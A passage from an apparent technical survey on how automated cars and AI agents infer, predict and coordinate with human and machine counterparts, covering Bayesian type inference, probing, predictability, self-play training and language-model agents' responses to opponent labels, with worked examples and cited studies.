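on average, so it pays only when *p* is above 5/6, or about 83 percent. Before the car has seen anything, *p* is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5, or 65 percent, and it should wait.

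The other car then slows smoothly, as 90 percent of automated cars and 40 percent of people do here. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, gives

chance of "automated" = (0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 0.27/0.55 = 49%

The chance of yielding is now 0.49 + 0.51 × 0.5, or 75 percent, which is still too low. If the car slows smoothly again, the same calculation starts from 49 percent.

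| Smooth slowings seen | Chance the car is automated | Chance it yields | Average result of going | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 65% | −1.10 | wait |
| 1 | 49% | 75% | −0.53 | wait |
| 2 | 68% | 84% | +0.05 | go |

The car gains little by going once it has seen two smooth slowings, and a second follows the first only 65 percent of the time, so a second look adds about 0.035 to the payoff on average. If pausing for that look reduces the payoff by more than this, the car should give way after the first look.

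The calculation assumes that the sightings are independent once the type is known. But a person who slows smoothly once is likely to do it again. If 70 percent of such people repeat it, and 95 percent of automated cars do, the second sighting raises the chance that the other car is automated to only 57 percent and the chance that it will yield to 78 percent. The car should then keep waiting.

People often slow down because they are about to give way, but the calculation also treats smooth slowing as evidence only of whether the counterpart is a person or a machine. Suppose people slow smoothly 60 percent of the time when they are going to yield and 20 percent of the time when they aren't. Overall, 40 percent of people still slow smoothly, but a person who does so now has a 75 percent chance of yielding instead of 50. Seeing the counterpart slow smoothly once raises the overall chance that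 it will yield to 87 percent, so the car should go at once.

### Regard for others

People also differ from one another, and some of those differences help to predict what they will do. Social value orientation, a measure from psychology, describes how much weight someone gives to another person's results. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, express it as an angle φ (phi):

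value of an action = cos φ × own reward + sin φ × other's reward

A driver with angle φ weights their own reward by cos φ and the other driver's by sin φ. At 0° the driver is egoistic and counts only their own reward. At 45° they are prosocial and count both rewards equally, and at 90° they are altruistic and count only the other driver's. At −45° they are competitive and want more reward than the other driver. If braking to let someone merge lowers a driver's reward by 1 and raises the merging driver's by 2, the driver brakes when 2 sin φ is greater than cos φ, which is true above about 27°.

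To estimate the angle, the software predicts the path a driver would take at each of several angles and picks the angle whose prediction best matches the path actually driven. Schwarting and colleagues tested this on recordings of 92 merges on US Highway 101. The baseline treated other cars as moving obstacles that keep to their lanes. The paper reports squared errors, and the last column uses their square roots to show the change in typical distance.

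| How the model treats the other driver | Squared position error | Typical distance error |
|---|---|---|
| As a moving obstacle | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| As an egoistic player in a game | 0.947 | 0.97 |
| With the best fixed angle for that merge | 0.821 | 0.91 |
| With an angle estimated continuously | 0.753 | 0.87 |

The reported 25 percent improvement therefore means that the typical distance fell by about 13 percent. Treating drivers as egoistic players achieved only a fifth of the improvement, so most of it came from the angle.

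The angle is probably not a fixed trait, however. In one merge, the driver in the main lane seemed egoistic at first, became more prosocial while dropping back to open a gap, and seemed egoistic again after the other car merged. Merging drivers were also more competitive on average than the drivers they merged in front of, which suggests the situation affects the estimate. In simulation, the estimate was accurate only while the cars were affecting each other, so a car can't reliably judge a driver's courtesy before the merge begins.

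A driver who is in no hurry may leave the same gap as a courteous one. *Interaction-Aware Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Forced Merging Scenario* (2023) therefore infers a driver's personal goals separately from their willingness to cooperate.

### Depth of reasoning and tolerance of risk

Drivers also differ in how far they think about what others will do. In level-*k* models, a level-0 driver follows a fixed rule, such as holding a constant speed. A level-1 driver chooses the best response to level-0 drivers, a level-2 driver the best response to level-1 drivers, and so on. If level-0 drivers never give way, level-1 drivers yield to everyone, and level-2 drivers expect others to yield and go first. This works when a level-2 driver meets a level-1 driver, but two level-2 drivers will both go, and two level-1 drivers will both wait.

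Köprülü and Yıldız (2021), in *Act to Reason*, address this problem with a simulated driver that can change level from moment to moment. They first train a policy for each level, then another that chooses among them based on the traffic visible to the driver. They conclude that this driver is more realistic in a highway merge than one with a fixed level.

Tolerance of risk is a further difference. Chandra, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Driving among Risk-Aware Human Drivers*, represent it by a number θ (theta) and replace an uncertain cost *C* with

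(1/θ) × log(average of e<sup>θ*C*</sup>)

A positive θ gives large losses more weight than they have in a plain average, so the driver avoids risk, while a negative θ gives them less. Suppose waiting brings a loss of 1, while going brings no loss nine times in ten and a loss of 5 otherwise. The average loss from going is 0.5, so a driver who is neutral about risk goes. A driver with θ at 1 treats going as a loss of about 2.8 and waits, while one with θ at −1 treats it as a loss of about 0.1 and goes.

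Chandra and colleagues estimate a driver's risk tolerance, θ, from five seconds of driving, using signs such as speeding, overtaking and weaving. When their planner assumed that every driver was risk-neutral, its error in the closest distance between cars was 10 percent larger. In another test, 26 of 27 people correctly identified the aggressive driver from paths the planner generated. This shows that the planner can produce driving that looks aggressive, but not that it measures real people's risk tolerance. The human drivers in the study used a keyboard in a simulator.

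### Does it help to know whether a machine is driving?

Software can often recognise automated cars by how they move. In *SVBRD-LLM*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) filmed a junction in Austin, Texas, and used a language model to find rules that separate Waymo cars from human-driven ones. The Waymo cars followed 3.1 seconds behind the car ahead, compared with 1.8 seconds for human drivers, and their acceleration changed more smoothly. Individual rules were right 61 to 79 percent of the time. With all 20 rules and five seconds of movement, the method was 90 percent accurate and identified 98 percent of the Waymo cars.

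Those scores imply that it also labelled about 30 percent of the human-driven cars as automated. In the worked example, such a label would raise the chance that the other car is automated from 30 to 58 percent. The chance that the other car yields would rise to 79 percent, so the car should still wait. If only 1 percent of cars were automated, about 97 percent of the cars labelled "automated" would have human drivers.

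In *Are you a robot?*, Maresca, Grazioli and colleagues (2024) found similar accuracy in a simulator. Their method was right about 80 percent of the time from video alone, and about 93 percent when it also had data such as the car's speed and acceleration. Each study compared people with only one company's driving software, so the cues may not work for another company's cars.

Neither study tested whether the label still improves predictions once a car's behaviour is known. The label should help only if people and machines that have behaved alike so far would act differently next. In the version of the example where slowing is also a sign of yielding, going once the other car has slowed smoothly one time is worth 0.24 on average. If the car also had the label, it would go when the other car was automated and wait when a person was driving, because a person would yield only 75 percent of the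 time. That policy is worth 0.49. But if the other car has almost stopped, and both kinds of car yield 99 percent of the time from there, the label makes no difference.

The label "person" or "machine" is therefore most useful early in an encounter, when there is little behaviour to go on. It may also help in unusual situations, such as at a dark traffic signal, where a person may lose patience and go while a robotaxi may be waiting for a remote assistant. An agent can recognise some robotaxis, such as Waymo's, by their visible roof sensors, without studying how they drive.

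### Learning by making a small move

An agent can also act to learn how its counterpart will respond. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, call this active information gathering, or probing. In the worked example, suppose that when the car edges forward, 95 percent of automated cars but only 20 percent of people slow immediately. Seeing the counterpart do so raises the chance that it is automated from 30 to 67 percent, and the chance that it will yield to just above 5/6. A single probe can therefore provide about as much evidence as two sightings of smooth slowing.

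Sadigh and colleagues' planner chooses probes by adding a reward for information to its usual reward for driving well:

reward = (uncertainty before − uncertainty after) + λ × driving reward

The constant λ (lambda) sets how much driving well counts compared with learning. The measure of uncertainty is entropy, −Σ *b* log *b*, where *b* is the probability of each type. It is zero when the type is certain and highest when all types are equally likely. For each manoeuvre, the planner predicts how an attentive driver and a distracted one would respond, and it favours manoeuvres where the responses would differ most. The three it produced were edging into the other driver's lane, braking slightly in front of them, and inching into a junction.

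Eight people then drove in a simulator, sometimes paying attention and sometimes playing a game on a phone. Probing identified their state more accurately than passive watching did. The car also backed off when the driver seemed distracted, for example by returning to its own lane. It gave "attentive" an average probability of 0.66 when drivers were attentive and 0.34 when they were distracted, but these averages combine both methods, so they don't measure how much probing added. The test was also fairly easy, because there were only two types and the researchers had told the drivers which one to be.

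Probing is most informative when types respond very differently, which is often when it is most dangerous. For example, braking in front of someone reveals whether they are distracted because a distracted driver may not brake in time. Sadigh and colleagues acknowledge that how to probe safely is unresolved, that they did not test whether people accept being probed, and that probing may make a calm driver aggressive. *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023) also reports that probing outperformed passive learning in simulation, but it too assumes that the person doesn't adapt.

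If a large fleet of robotaxis probed often, drivers would probably learn that a robotaxi edging forward was only testing them. More of them would then refuse to yield, and the probe would reveal less. Two automated cars that probe each other could also keep edging forward and backing up without either going through.

### Why it can pay to be easy to read

The counterpart is also trying to predict what the agent will do. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, a later paper on probing, argues that cars which treat human drivers as obstacles to avoid are safe but "defensive and opaque". If people can't tell what a car is about to do, they may make a choice that is bad for both sides.

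*When Should a Leader Act Suboptimally?* (Karabag, Smith and colleagues, 2023) studies this with a repeated leader-follower game. The leader, an automated car, commits to stopping with a fixed probability *p*. The follower, a pedestrian, doesn't know *p* and estimates it from how often the car has stopped before. Each cell lists the car's result first, then the pedestrian's.

| | Pedestrian waits | Pedestrian crosses |
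|---|---|---|
| **Car stops** | 0, 2 | 0, 1 |
| **Car proceeds** | 2, 0 | −8, 1 |

Crossing without waiting is always worth 1 to the pedestrian, because they get across but risk a fine. Waiting is worth 2*p*, where *p* is the probability that the car stops, so the pedestrian should wait if the car stops more than half the time. If the pedestrian knew *p*, the car would do best by stopping just over half the time, which would give it an average payoff of about 1 per encounter.

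However, a pedestrian who has seen the car only once will assume that it always does what it did then. If it proceeded, the pedestrian crosses, and the car has to make an emergency stop if it proceeds again. The car's average result in the second encounter is therefore 2*p*(1 − *p*) − 8(1 − *p*)².

| How often the car stops | Car's result if the pedestrian knows this | Car's result after one observation |
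|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.98 | −1.42 |
| 60% | 0.80 | −0.80 |
| 75% | 0.50 | −0.13 |
| 90% | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

Karabag and colleagues call the difference between the two results the inferability gap. They prove an upper limit on the gap that shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of past encounters and is lower when the leader's behaviour is less random. In one of their simulations, the strategy that would have been best against a fully informed pedestrian still did worse than more predictable ones after 100 encounters.

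Twenty-four people then played a similar game in a driving simulator. Each participant turned left at a T-junction while an automated car approached on the through road. Participants met two kinds of automated car, 15 times each, and earned points according to the table. Cars that stopped 60 percent of the time should have earned more than those that stopped 75 or 90 percent, but they earned less. The 60 percent cars averaged below zero, so a car that always stopped would have done better.

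The study tested six kinds of car with only about eight participants each, and no one was in danger. Participants also departed from the theory by stopping more than their experience justified, which helped the cars that rarely stopped. Still, the study supports the main prediction that partly random behaviour can leave an agent worse off overall while people are still learning.

A car can follow a fixed rule and still look random. If it stops for anyone more than 22 metres away and proceeds otherwise, a pedestrian who can't judge distances that precisely will see it stop sometimes but not always. To be predictable to the people around it, a car has to base its behaviour on things they can see.

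### Readable but not exploitable

Being predictable also makes an agent easier to exploit. In Karabag and colleagues' game, the car that always stops avoids every emergency but earns nothing. In the crossing game, pedestrians step out in front of a car when they are sure it will stop.

Whether predictability helps depends on how closely the two sides' goals align. Karabag and colleagues split a game into a cooperative part, the average of the two players' payoffs, and a competitive part, half the difference between them. If the competitive part is small, the leader can do what suits the follower best, which is completely predictable and lowers the leader's payoff only slightly. The leader can randomise as it would against an opponent when the cooperative part is small, because a follower who mispredicts the leader mostly lowers their own payoff.

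Their proof limits the loss from being misread to twice the smaller of the two parts' spreads. This limit is useful when one part has a very small spread, but in most awkward road encounters both parts matter, because both drivers want to avoid a crash and each wants to go first. In the car and pedestrian game, the spreads are 4.5 and 5.5, so the limit is 9, while the car can earn about 1 at best.

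A reasonable compromise is for an agent to take turns in a predictable order and not hesitate when its own turn comes. At a four-way stop, an automated car could always set off promptly when it is next, but still brake for anyone already in its path. People can learn this rule quickly, though someone willing to step into the road can still make the car stop.

### Acting acceptably against every plausible type

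An agent can misjudge its counterpart's type, so it also needs to limit the harm a mistake can do. Suppose the car in the worked example can creep forward instead of going or waiting. Creeping gains 0.6 if the other car yields, because the car still gets through but a little later than if it had gone, and loses 0.2 if the other car doesn't yield, because the car has to stop again. The table shows the average result against three types, including one that never yields.

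| Type of counterpart | Go | Wait | Creep forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always yields | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Yields half the time | −2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Never yields | −5 | 0 | −0.2 |

A car that planned only for the worst case would always wait, and on a busy road it might never get through. A less extreme rule is to reject any action that could lose more than a set limit against any plausible type, then choose the remaining action with the best average result. With a limit of 0.5, the car rejects going and creeps forward, which has an average result of 0.32 before the car has seen anything.

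Creeping also reduces the need to identify the counterpart. After two smooth slowings, creeping is worth 0.47 and going only 0.05. Even without the limit, going is better only when the chance that the counterpart will yield is above 92 percent, compared with 83 percent when waiting was the only alternative.

The weak point of this approach is the list of plausible types. Sadigh and colleagues expect some aggressive drivers to speed up when a car edges into their lane. If such a driver could cause a collision by speeding up, creeping would not be a safe choice.

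*An Interaction-aware Evaluation Method for Highly Automated Vehicles* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) offers a more systematic way to build the list. It combines level-*k* reasoning with social value orientation to create a library of simulated drivers, and tests an automated car's merging against them. The library stops at level 2 because experiments in economics suggest that people rarely reason further. After each batch of tests, the method selects more cases like those the car handled badly, while still trying cases whose outcomes are uncertain. The paper reports that this approach found a wider range of failures than other ways of choosing tests.

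Even this library leaves out competitive drivers, on the grounds that driving is not competitive, although Schwarting and colleagues found some in their recordings. It also models the other driver as a person, so a car that passes every test could still get stuck facing another company's robotaxi. Developers could add other companies' software to such tests, or at least simulated cars that wait indefinitely or copy the tested car's moves.

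Waiting can carry risks that the zeros in the table leave out. A car that stops at the end of a slip road may be in more danger than one that merges into a tight gap. Schwarting and colleagues cite a 2018 analysis of Californian crashes involving automated cars. In 57 percent of them, a human driver had hit the automated car from behind, in many cases after it did something unexpected. The limit on losses should therefore apply to waiting as well as going. The limit won't stop people from taking advantage of the car, but each time they do, the car loses a few seconds instead of risking a crash.

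## Training agents to work with both people and other agents

An agent trained by reinforcement learning learns to deal with whatever it encountered in training. The traffic-smoothing policies on I-24 trained among simulated human drivers, but many other agents train by self-play, with copies of themselves. In self-play, the partners improve along with the agent, and developers don't need a model of human behavior. The method has produced superhuman players of chess and Go. However, an agent that works perfectly with its copies can still work poorly with people or other agents.

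### How copies settle on a convention

Suppose two cars meet head-on on a narrow, unmarked road. Each can keep to its right or its left, and both get the result in the table.

| | B keeps right | B keeps left |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps right** | 1 | 0 |
| **A keeps left** | 0 | 1 |

If B keeps right with probability *q*, A's expected reward is *q* for keeping right and 1 − *q* for keeping left. In self-play, both cars use the same policy. If *q* starts at 0.52, keeping right has a slightly higher expected reward, so training raises *q*. That increases the advantage of keeping right, and *q* continues to rise until it reaches 1. If *q* starts at 0.48, it falls to 0. The policy's random initialization therefore determines the convention, and the agent gets a perfect score of 1 with its copies either way.

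If people on this road keep right nine times in ten, an agent that learned to keep right scores 0.9 with them, and one that learned to keep left scores 0.1. Developers can't tell from the training score alone which agent they have.

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, explain why success at games like Go is a poor guide to how well an agent will work with others. In a game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an agent can plan for the worst case, and an opponent's mistake can only help it. But when the two sides share a goal, a move the agent didn't expect can lower the score for both.

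### Cooking with copies and with people

Carroll and colleagues tested this in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two players share a small kitchen, where they put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook and serve it for 20 points. One of the five kitchens has a loop that players can walk round in either direction, and they block each other if they go in opposite directions.

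The self-play agents scored very well when paired with copies of themselves. When paired with a computer model of human play, they struggled to match an agent that simply imitated people. In the kitchen with the loop, the self-play agents usually expected one direction of travel for each part of the task. People used both directions, so the agents kept colliding with them until the human gave way. In another kitchen, the agents used only one of the two pots, so an agent could stand waiting for the human to serve soup from that pot while the human was filling the other.

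The paper's remedy was to train the agent with a model of people. The researchers recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen and divided them into two sets. They used the first set to train a network to predict a player's next action, a method called behavioural cloning, and made this network the agent's partner during reinforcement learning. They used the second set to train a separate model for testing. Agents often let their partner do the work if it was competent from the start, so in four of the kitchens training began with self-play and shifted gradually to the human model.

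Sixty people then played with the agents. In three kitchens, the agent trained with the human model scored higher than the agents trained without human data. In the other two, it scored about as well as the best of them. The gap was smaller than in simulation, probably because real people learned the self-play agents' habits and adapted to them.

The overall advantage over plain self-play was statistically significant (*p* = 0.01), but that result excludes 41 games, many of them because participants had watched or obstructed the agent instead of cooking. With all the games included, *p* rises to 0.06. People obstruct machines outside the laboratory too, so the second figure matters at least as much.

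Training with a human model also depends on the model's accuracy. Carroll and colleagues built a planning agent that did well when it knew exactly how its partner would behave. When its model of its partner came from different recordings, the agent often got stuck in a loop and served little or nothing.

### A varied pool of partners

The improvement might also have come simply from the agent encountering more situations, because a cloned human behaves erratically. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, but *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) showed how much variety can achieve. Its method, fictitious co-play, has three steps.

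1. Train 32 agents by self-play, each from a different random start, so that they can settle on different conventions.
2. Save each agent before training, when it reaches half its final score, and at the end. This gives 96 partners of varied skill.
3. Freeze the partners and train a new agent with them. The partners can't adapt, so the new agent has to.

In the two-car example, about half the trained partners would keep right and half would keep left. Always choosing the same side would not score much above 0.5, so the agent would have to learn to infer its partner's type during the encounter by watching which way the other car starts to steer.

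In a study with 114 people, teams with a fictitious co-play agent delivered more soup than teams with agents trained by self-play, in a population that learned together, or with a human model. People also preferred the fictitious co-play agent as a partner, though only narrowly over the agent trained with a human model (*p* = 0.047). That agent might have done better with a better human model, since the one for each kitchen was built from only half of five recorded games.

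Most of the benefit came from including unskilled partners, as these results with simulated partners show.

| Training pool | Deliveries with a model of human play | Deliveries with an untrained partner |
|---|---|---|
| 32 agents at three stages of training | 10.6 | 8.6 |
| The same number, fully trained only | 4.7 | 1.0 |
| 4 agents at three stages of training | 8.4 | not reported |

Training with twelve partners of mixed skill prepared agents far better for playing with humans than training with 32 experts did. The human players often stood still, which fully trained agents rarely do, so an agent trained only with experts has little practice at working around someone who isn't moving.

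A pool of training partners can include every level of skill and still leave out some people's preferences. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a kitchen where onion soup is quicker to make than tomato soup. Every partner trained to maximise the score makes onion soup, so the final agent never trains with a partner that prefers tomato soup. When it later works with someone who does, it spoils the tomato soup by adding onions. The paper adds training partners with preferences that the official score does not reward.

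Another approach is to deliberately make the conventions in the pool differ, rather than rely on random starts. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) did this, and in the kitchen with the loop its agent scored higher on average with people than an expert human partner did. The convention that ordinary self-play found suited only about half of the situations in which conventions mattered.

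More recent work also varies the task. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) trains agents with varied partners in varied Overcooked kitchens, and reports better results than five earlier methods, including fictitious co-play, in a study with 73 people. Carroll and colleagues had suggested in 2019 that training one agent on many kitchens might force it to learn more general ways to coordinate. However, the new study tested people in only two kitchens, and Overcooked always gives both players the same score, whereas drivers sharing a road usually have separate goals.

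### Self-play with a penalty for driving unlike people

A third remedy keeps self-play but uses human data to influence which convention it reaches. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, first trained a policy *h* to imitate 30 minutes of recorded driving. They then trained a new policy π by self-play, with a penalty at each step for differing from *h*:

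reward − λ*D*, where *D* = Σ *h*(*a*) log[*h*(*a*)/π(*a*)]

The sum runs over every possible action *a*, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. *D*, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two policies match. It becomes very large when π assigns almost no probability to an action that people often take.

In the two-car example, *h* is 0.9 for right and 0.1 for left. An agent that keeps right 99 times in 100 has a *D* of 0.14, and one that keeps left 99 times in 100 has a *D* of 3.82. Each scores about 0.98 when paired with a copy of itself, so even a small λ makes keeping right the better choice. The penalty can therefore lead an agent to adopt a human convention without lowering its score much.

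Cornelisse and Vinitsky tested their policies on 10,000 new scenes, first with copies of a policy controlling every car, and then with the policy controlling one car while the others repeated their recorded movements.

| Training | Collisions with copies | Collisions with recorded traffic | Reached the goal in recorded traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 14.1% | 14.4% | 44.0% |
| Plain self-play | 8.9% | 27.3% | 67.4% |
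| Self-play with penalty | 6.4% | 14.7% | 76.3% |

These collision rates are far too high for a real car, partly because the policies trained on only 200 scenes. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) repeated the idea with about 63 years of simulated driving. The table gives the percentage of scenes with each result. "At fault" means the tested car caused the collision.

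| Result | Plain self-play | Penalty from 30 minutes of data | Penalty from 30 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| At-fault collision, recorded traffic | 2.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Other collision, recorded traffic | 0.6 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| Left the road, recorded traffic | 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Reached the goal without any of these | 96.7 | 96.8 | 97.6 |
| Collision with copies | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

Half an hour of data cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds, but the share of fully successful trips hardly changed because the car left the road more often and other cars hit it more often. The policy with the penalty took an average of 6.4 seconds to finish a scene, compared with 3.8 for plain self-play. Slower driving probably explains some of the policy's advantage, but is also closer to how people drive.

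A system trained only by imitation, on 52 days of recordings, had the opposite weakness. It caused collisions in 1.6 percent of scenes with recorded traffic but collided in 6.1 percent of scenes with copies of itself. Both rates would need to be low in a city with thousands of identical robotaxis.

The "human" data in both studies came from the Waymo car that made each recording, because its position data is the most accurate. Chung and colleagues count these cars as automated in their study of lane changes. Some of the driving style the penalty preserves may therefore be Waymo's rather than a person's.

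### Self-play without human data

The strongest evidence against the need for human data comes from *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner et al., 2025). The researchers trained one policy by self-play over 1.6 billion km of driving in a simulator called Gigaflow, with up to 150 road users in a scene. The policy then beat the best specialised systems on three standard driving tests without training on any of them. In one test, based on Waymo recordings, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes. The researchers examined each collision and judged that the policy could have avoided only five.

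Gigaflow's cars were all copies, but each received its own randomly chosen weights for goals such as arriving, staying in lane and stopping at red lights. Some drove cautiously, some tended to run lights and a few would drive against the traffic. Each car could see only its own weights, so it had to cope with other cars whose driving style it didn't know. This is close to the idea behind fictitious co-play. The training used no recordings of people, but the rewards included human conventions such as stop signs and lanes.

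Later work suggests that this variety matters more than the amount of training. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) trained self-play policies with fixed rewards for 100 billion steps. The policies' at-fault collision rate was close to zero when they drove among copies of themselves, but about ten times as high among cars that followed a simple rule-based model, and more training didn't close the gap. Gigaflow trained for about ten times as many steps, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variety, but the lack of steady improvement makes it unlikely that extra training alone would be enough.

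Varied rewards may not be enough on a smaller scale either. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) used Gigaflow's ideas to train driving policies for the Estonian city of Tartu. The policies handled junctions without collisions, but they ignored stop signs. They also relied too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate, as one would expect of a car that has only met copies of itself. *SHRED* (2026) widens the variety of road users by training vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists together, with separate rules of movement and rewards for each. In Gigaflow, pedestrians move according to the same equations as vehicles.

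### When the recorded people cannot react

No person reacted to Gigaflow's policy in any of the tests, although the abstract describes it as driving "amidst human drivers". In the test based on Waymo recordings, a rule-based model called the Intelligent Driver Model controlled the other cars along paths that people had driven. It adjusts a car's speed to the car ahead and can't negotiate over who goes first. A second test, nuPlan, used the same kind of model, and Distelzweig and colleagues found that a simple planner could score almost perfectly on it by following its lane and checking for collisions. Gigaflow's results are good evidence that its policy drives competently in varied traffic, but only weak evidence that it can coordinate with people.

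Full replay, in which other road users repeat exactly what they did in the recording, can make a car look worse than it is. If the tested car drives more slowly than the one in the recording, the replayed car behind may hit it, although a real driver would brake. Four of Gigaflow's 15 collisions in nuPlan involved pedestrians who walked into the car while it was stopped or trying to avoid them.

Replay can also make a car look better than it is. Suppose a recorded driver waited at a junction because the original car approached quickly. In the replay that driver still waits, even if the tested car slows down and hesitates. A real driver might take the hesitation as an invitation to go, just as the tested car starts to move. Replay tests whether a car can drive among people who don't react to it, so it can't reproduce that misunderstanding, a standoff, or a driver who takes advantage of a cautious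 car.

Counting only at-fault collisions excludes many that would be unfair to count, but it can also excuse bad driving. For example, a car that brakes for no visible reason may cause someone to hit it from behind.

Some of the apparent disadvantage of self-play may also come from the test. Distelzweig and colleagues scored several planners out of 100 on scenes with a lot of interaction.

| Tested planner | Traffic of self-play copies | Rule-based traffic | Replayed traffic |
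|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play policy | 59.5 | 46.7 | 38.8 |
| Rule-based planner | 29.1 | 24.0 | 20.6 |
| Imitation of people | 33.3 | 27.7 | 37.7 |

The self-play policy's score falls by 35 percent from the first column to the last. The rule-based planner's score falls by 29 percent, even though it never trained with anyone. Replayed traffic is evidently harder for both, so self-play can't account for the whole drop. The collision rates are better evidence that the policy had become too dependent on copies of itself.

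### Training for a changing mixture

The best convention for a new car can depend on how many cars are automated. Suppose the existing automated cars in the two-car example all learned to keep left, while people keep right nine times in ten. If the automated share is *a*, a new car scores 0.9(1 − *a*) by keeping right and 0.1(1 − *a*) + *a* by keeping left. Keeping right is better until the share reaches 44 percent, and keeping left is better after that. If the first automated cars had kept right, new cars would never need to switch. Where people already have a workable convention, automated cars should learn it before they become numerous.

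A penalty based on human data is a good way to do this, but it is subject to the causality gap that Rahmani and colleagues describe. If drivers learn to push in ahead of robotaxis, a car trained on earlier recordings will expect too much courtesy. *TerraZero* (2026) raises a related objection, that the penalty keeps a policy close to recorded behaviour when self-play might find something better. Developers can reduce both problems by collecting new recordings as the share grows and by keeping λ small where people have no settled convention.

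A sensible training population for an automated car would include several models of people, some of them hesitant, impatient or ready to take advantage of a cautious car. It would also include copies of the agent, older versions of its software and cars built to behave like those of rival companies. The share of automated cars should vary from scene to scene, ranging from none of the other cars to all of them. Encounters between automated cars matter even when such cars are rare. If 5 percent of cars are automated and spread at random, about a quarter of all groups of 20 cars contain at least two of them.

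An agent trained with a wide variety of partners may be less efficient with the counterparts it usually meets. The variety also helps only if the agent can see enough to tell what its counterpart is doing. Unrealistic partners could make the agent needlessly timid, so developers should compare the training partners' behavior with what people and other companies' cars actually do.

### Testing with copies, strangers and people

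Tests with copies are easy to run and show whether agents in a fleet will obstruct one another, but they can't reveal an arbitrary convention. Cross-play, another easy test, can reveal one by pairing the agent with a version trained from a different random start. In the two-car example, two separately trained agents agree only half the time, so the average score falls from 1 to 0.5 and exposes the problem before anyone is at risk. Cross-play can still miss habits that every version shares, such as always making onion soup.

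Agents built by other teams, with different rewards and methods, are a harder test. Researchers should report results separately for each kind of counterpart, because an average depends on how often each kind appears. Suppose a self-driving car succeeds in 99 percent of encounters with people but only 60 percent of those with a rival company's robotaxis. If the robotaxis make up 5 percent of its encounters, its overall success rate is 97 percent, which hides the problem. If they make up half, the rate falls to about 80 percent.

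Tests with people need live participants who can react, as in the Overcooked studies or a driving simulator, and should last long enough for people to learn the agent's habits. Carroll and colleagues' participants learned to step out of the way of agents that wouldn't change course, which raised the team's score but left the human to do all the adapting. Testers should therefore record both how well the pair did and who gave way. They should also keep participants who try to obstruct the agent and report their results separately.

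## Language-model agents that deal with people and with other agents

A large language model is a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to produce more text. Agents built on such models can take part in almost anything that people do in writing. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) point out in *Magentic Marketplace* that shopping agents already browse websites made for people, and that other agents answer customers' questions for companies such as Amazon and Expedia. When an agent asks a shop about a refund, bids in an auction, suggests a time for a meeting or answers a post, either a person or another agent may respond.

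An AI agent can hide that it is an AI more easily in text than on a road. People can recognize a Waymo by the sensors on its roof, but a language-model agent can write under any name. Its owner may also have a reason not to disclose that it is an AI, since *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026) finds that players presented as AI got worse terms.

Sending messages also takes an agent little effort and carries little risk. An automated car that edges forward to test another driver risks a collision, while a language-model agent can send a hundred enquiries with almost no effort and make promises it won't keep. Messages can still build trust. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) describes communication as the most powerful way to sustain cooperation between people, and points out that researchers have hardly tested whether it works between people and AI agents.

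Finally, the counterpart may be the same model. Users tend to choose from the few most capable models, so the agents on both sides of a deal often share one, according to Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*

### What a label changes

An agent can respond to what it is told about a counterpart or to what the counterpart does. To separate these effects, an experimenter would label some people "human" and others "AI", do the same with AI agents, and compare all four combinations. Recent experiments mostly test one half of this design.

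Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, tested whether models play a game differently when only the description of their imaginary opponents changes. Everyone in the game picks a number from 0 to 100, and the number closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If the others pick at random, the average is about 50 and the best guess is about 33. If the others all work that out and guess 33, the best guess is 22, and so on down to 0, the equilibrium. Each of 28 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google played 50 times against "humans", 50 times against "other AI models" and 50 times against "AI models like you".

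In 21 of the models, guesses were clearly lower against AI. The median guess of these 21 was 20 against humans and 0 against either kind of AI. The mean was 19.0 against humans, 5.4 against other AI models and 3.7 against models "like you". Cohen's *d*, the average difference divided by its standard deviation, was 2.58 between humans and other AI models, which is very large, and 0.65 between other AI models and models "like you". But Kim calculated both figures only for models that had already shown the difference, which inflates them. The paper also describes the second label as "advanced AI models" in one place, which would encourage lower guesses.

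Kim interprets the pattern as self-awareness. A simpler explanation is that the models have learned from text how people play. People's most common guesses are between 22 and 33, so 20 is a good reply to them. Guessing 0 against AI agents is riskier, because GPT-3.5's median guess was 50 whoever its opponents were. If one opponent in ten guesses 50 and the rest guess 0, a guess of 3 beats a guess of 0.

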